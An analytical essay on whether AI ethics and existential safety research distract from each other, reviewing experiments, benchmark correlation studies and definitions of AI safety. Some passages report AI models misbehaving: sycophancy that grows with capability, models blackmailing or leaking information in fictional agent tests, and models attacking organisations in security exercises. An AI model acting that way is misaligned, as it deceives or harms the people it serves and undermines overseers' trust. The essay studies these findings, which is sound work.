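The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) was set up to cover both safety and ethics, and Roytburg and Miller addressed their study to its members. They praise it as a first step, but complain that its call for papers still tends to put the two subjects in separate tracks. The expert who complained about the safety groups' money had noticed that money can also divide a shared venue. Participants in a common programme may still mean different things by alignment.

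Roytburg and Miller recommend joint tracks and workshops that accept only papers co-written by technical researchers and social scientists, with reviewers from both sides. They also want shared benchmarks. One might require a model to resist jailbreaking and treat different groups of people fairly at the same time, so that a developer couldn't improve one score by sacrificing the other. They suggest exchanging methods as well. Interpretability tools from safety research could help auditors find the source of a model's bias, and ethics researchers' experience of involving the public in design could help decide which "human values" a system should follow.

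Compulsory co-authorship would increase the number of links between the groups, but some of those partnerships would exist only to satisfy the rule. The organisers of such a venue could judge whether it had worked by checking how many partners wrote a second paper together without being required to.

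## Does each framing draw attention away from the other?

Some AI ethics researchers think that talk of extinction takes attention and resources from people whom AI systems are already harming, so joint workshops would not remove their reason to keep their distance from the existential safety community. Existential safety researchers complain, in turn, that describing alignment in everyday terms lets ordinary product work be mistaken for protection against disaster.

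### The case that extinction is a distraction

The criticism that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms is older than ChatGPT. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace it to a 2016 commentary by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also said that stories about superintelligence, while important, might distract from more pressing issues.

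The argument intensified in 2023, after the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, replied that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru saw the warnings as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. The linguist Emily Bender suggested that elites worry about extinction because AI is unlikely to hurt them in any other way.

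*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, bases the argument on scarcity, so it doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only so many risks, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. Extinction has an unfair advantage in this competition because, however unlikely it is, anyone who treats it as an infinite loss can rank it above every harm to workers or privacy. Richards and colleagues are AI researchers, one of them at Google. They accept that some research on extinction risk should continue, but object to making it a global priority.

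Their argument combines four claims that need different evidence:

- **Public attention.** People who hear about extinction worry less about discrimination or misinformation.
- **Policy.** Legislators write rules for imaginary systems instead of existing ones.
- **Talent.** Students and researchers who might have worked on present harms choose extreme risks instead.
- **Money.** Funders do the same with their grants.

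### Five headlines about the end of the world

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the first claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Participants were assigned to read either nothing or five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would have the same tone. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened. The table shows how the existential headlines changed their answers.

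| Belief | Scale | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (first) | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely | 1–10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact | 1–10 | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Testing that many at the usual 5% level would produce three or four false positives even if headlines had no effect, so they corrected for the number of tests. Both results in the first row remained significant, as did the 0.18 in the second row, which is in the opposite direction from what distraction would predict.

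The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point drop, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. It did not recur in the larger third study, and the simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale. Participants in the third study also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

A message test with 1,063 respondents supports the same conclusion. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns centred on extinction have not kept the public engaged, but that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If warnings of extinction don't hold people's attention well, they are unlikely to draw much of it away from other subjects.

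The LessWrong post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from Hoes and Gilardi's study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Her caution is justified, because the experiments couldn't detect some kinds of distraction. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could worry about all of them at once, but a minister with room for only one AI bill has to choose. The researchers also decided what everyone read. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may replace one about a biased hiring system, so readers may never learn about the bias.

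No one in the experiments divided up a research budget, so the results can't show whether a foundation gives less to research on discrimination because its staff worry about extinction.

### Laws, careers and grants

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at the claims about politics and industry. Most of them are philosophers, and one works at the Future of Life Institute, which paid for much of the early alignment research. They split the distraction argument into four supposed effects of talking about existential risk:

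1. It increases hype and investment.
2. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets companies steer discussion towards the future.
4. It leads politicians to legislate for future systems.

For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI had risen almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. Executives were prominent in the debate, but executives are prominent in debates about many industries, and tobacco and energy companies usually played down the risks of their products. They found little evidence that AI companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom,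 signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems in 2024 and vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported", though they accepted that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased text from training data may do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe.

This is a fair judgement of the evidence, but there could still be an effect that studies haven't detected. Even if interest in present harms has grown, it may be lower than it would have been if nobody had mentioned extinction. The Californian example shows that a state can deal with deepfakes while it argues about catastrophe, but legislators might have passed other bills if they hadn't spent part of the year on SB 1047.

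A better argument about policy is that remedies can conflict. Richards and colleagues point out that restricting the open release of AI models might help prevent a system from escaping human control, but could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. This would be a problem even if legislators had unlimited time. Wang, who wrote about the disputed meanings of "safety" shortly before SB 1047 was vetoed, adds that a model could satisfy the bill and still fall short of the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covers discrimination. A model that follows the Blueprint could also cause a disaster.

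The claims about talent and money are harder to judge. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the grievances of both sides. AI ethics researchers complain that the existential safety community is better at recruiting college students and placing sympathetic people in influential positions, and that companies attract staff by making their work sound momentous. Some existential safety researchers deny that they have more resources.

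A student who chooses alignment research is lost to AI ethics only if she would otherwise have gone there, and she might have joined an advertising company instead. Similarly, a donor who fears extinction might never have funded research on fairness. But even a programme as large as Humanity AI might have raised more if donors weren't also being asked to fund work on extinction risk. To find out, someone would have to ask students and funders about their second choices.

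### When a better product counts as a safer one

Richards and colleagues say that prioritizing existential risk may impair work on known risks, but that "the converse is not true". But if money and attention are scarce, work on known risks also leaves less for work on existential risk. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* reports the existential safety community's fear that dealing only with present harms would be like rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

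The reverse charge also concerns what "safety" means. If the word covers anything that makes a chatbot behave better, a company can train a more capable model, report higher scores on safety tests, and claim progress on a problem it hasn't worked on. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how easily this could happen.

They combined 26 chat models' results on tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. For *n* models, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are no ties,

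correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of all the *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1)).

If both lists rank five models in the same order, except that the second and third swap places, the sum is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. In the table, a higher score on a test always means a safer model.

| Test | What the model has to do | Correlation with capability |
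|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Give good answers in a conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treat people alike regardless of age, gender or race | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resist tricks that elicit harmful answers | −0.31 |
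| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoid stereotyped guesses | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

About half of the tests they studied rose closely with capability, so a developer could improve its scores just by training a larger model.

These results only partly support the charge against everyday language. Scores on MT-Bench, which rewards the helpfulness that sells chatbots, did rise with capability. But so did scores on the tests for scalable oversight, a topic popular with researchers who worry about superintelligence, while scores on most of the bias tests didn't. On this evidence, fairness researchers had kept their subject more distinct from general progress in capability than some existential safety researchers had. Many of Ren's co-authors worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, so they had no obvious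 reason to favour that conclusion.

A safety property can matter even if it improves with capability. A chatbot that invents fewer drug doses is safer, whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues recommended that researchers spend their time on problems that won't go away just because models get larger. Sycophancy, which got worse in more capable models, is a good example.

Their models are now old, but later studies have found similar problems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 48 usable benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models tended to do worse.

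They also found a flaw in the accuracy score from BBQ, which is often the only bias result companies publish with a new model. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their results on reasoning tests than with their results on other bias tests. A company could therefore report less bias when its model had mainly improved at reasoning, the kind of confusion the dilution argument predicts.

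Some of the agreement between tests comes from their format. Desai and colleagues found that two tests were more likely to rank models alike if a language model graded both than if both were meant to measure the same thing.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied models that act as agents. It measured knowledge partly with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that Ren and colleagues had listed as a scalable oversight test. Knowledge correlated at 0.60 with completing customer-service tasks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across a larger group of 40, a change that could be due to chance. Mistral-Large blackmailed someone or leaked information in 85% of its decisions, and o3-mini did so in 1%. The study was small and exploratory, but it suggests that developers can't rely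 on greater knowledge to improve scores on tests of blackmail and leaking.

A model may not need knowledge to get a good safety score. In one of the benchmarks examined, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches 100% of the unsafe records, and 52.7% of its warnings are correct. The benchmark's main score combines these two percentages, so the program gets 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models.

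These studies support the narrower complaint that people can mistake capability for safety. They don't show that research on everyday harms takes people or money from research on extreme risks. Showing that would require evidence of what researchers and funders would otherwise have chosen, which the distraction argument also lacks.

### What 383 papers were about

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) took another approach in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewing 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed. They were concerned that equating AI safety with existential risk could exclude researchers who come to the subject differently, mislead the public, and turn people who doubt that risk against safety measures.

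They sorted the papers into eight groups by the risks they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled photographs in the data used to train an image classifier. The second largest dealt with the lack of monitoring and included research on explaining a model's decisions. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contained work on corrigibility and a few papers that directly discussed existential risk.

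Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh finished their search on 1 November 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. They left out LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and most preprints, although they added some influential ones by following citations from 11 well-known papers. They acknowledge these gaps, which probably led them to undercount existential safety research.

The search terms may also have favoured the main result. Besides a term for AI, a paper's title, abstract or keywords had to contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". In statistics, a "robust" method copes with noise and outliers, so searching for that word is likely to find many papers about them. The search had no equivalent term for corrigibility, loss of control, fairness or privacy.

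The reviewers removed papers that showed no clear concern with making AI safe, and kept only about one in seven of the 2,783 they had found. This must have excluded many routine statistics papers. But the order of the groups could still depend on the search terms. Dropping "robust" and counting again would be an easy check.

The review is good evidence that a large body of safety research doesn't depend on a fear of extinction. It doesn't show how much of the whole field's effort went into each subject, and it didn't test the three concerns about framing. An existential safety researcher might even see the result as support for the dilution argument. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between image models' general accuracy and their accuracy on unusually difficult photographs. If noise and outliers behave similarly, the largest group of papers addresses a problem that ordinary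 progress is already reducing.

### Would one definition end the argument?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI systems. Research on bias and research on extinction would then belong to the same field. They argue that the two subjects often share causes, because a model's training data can lead it to produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions.

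They also object to gatekeeping, where two teams might run almost identical experiments on a current model but only the team that mentions future catastrophes would count as doing safety research. Under their definition, researchers on both subjects would share conferences, companies would merge their "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders would judge projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent.

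Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the worry that catastrophic risks would lose priority. They reply that research on these risks would still come first if it prevented the most harm, but no longer automatically. They suspect it doesn't prevent the most harm.

Funders would struggle to compare a measurable reduction in hiring discrimination with an unmeasured reduction in the chance of extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. A cautious funder might therefore always choose that work, even if work on future systems would prevent more harm. A separate budget for extreme risks is a crude solution, but it protects research whose benefits nobody can yet measure.

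Their definition also depends on what researchers aim to do, so it wouldn't stop a well-meaning team from improving capability and calling it safety. Ren and colleagues would count as safety only those goals that researchers can show, by measurement, to be distinct from general capability. AI ethics researchers may object for a different reason. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that much work on power, legitimacy and justice isn't about reducing harm, so defining the field by harm would leave out some of what those researchers care about most.

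Others have tried to drop the labels "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone had already replaced them with four separate dimensions in 2020. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* argues that "near-term" makes people who study discrimination sound short-sighted, although discrimination will persist. "Long-term" flatters the people who use it and may be wrong, because a loss of control could do serious harm within a decade. The security exercises in which Claude models attacked real organisations have since made "long-term" an even worse name for that problem.

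Better labels would prevent some insults, but they wouldn't settle the underlying disagreement. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* says that the groups differ mainly in how likely they think AI is to escape human control. It calls them "Ethics" and "Alignment", while acknowledging that these labels aren't perfect either. Some AI ethics researchers would first want the other side to concede that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real.

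The last proposal is to treat small harms as a possible route to catastrophe. Kasirzadeh, co-author of the 383-paper review, distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" existential risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite that work when they argue that many catastrophic risks are scaled-up versions of familiar social harms. For example, AI could permanently deprive people of political power by gradually undermining democratic processes.

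Suppose a country begins with 50 points of public trust in its elections. Fake videos destroy 3 points a year, while courts, journalists and schools restore 2. Trust runs out after 50 years, although no single year looks disastrous. If those institutions restore 3 points a year instead, trust stays at 50.

The argument therefore depends on whether people repair the damage as fast as AI causes it, and on whether the final loss would be permanent. Without evidence on both points, almost any persistent problem could count as an existential risk, and the term would no longer help set priorities. Even where harms accumulate, preventing them may not help with a sudden loss of control. For example, a company that removed every bias from its hiring software would still need to know whether it could shut down a much more powerful system.
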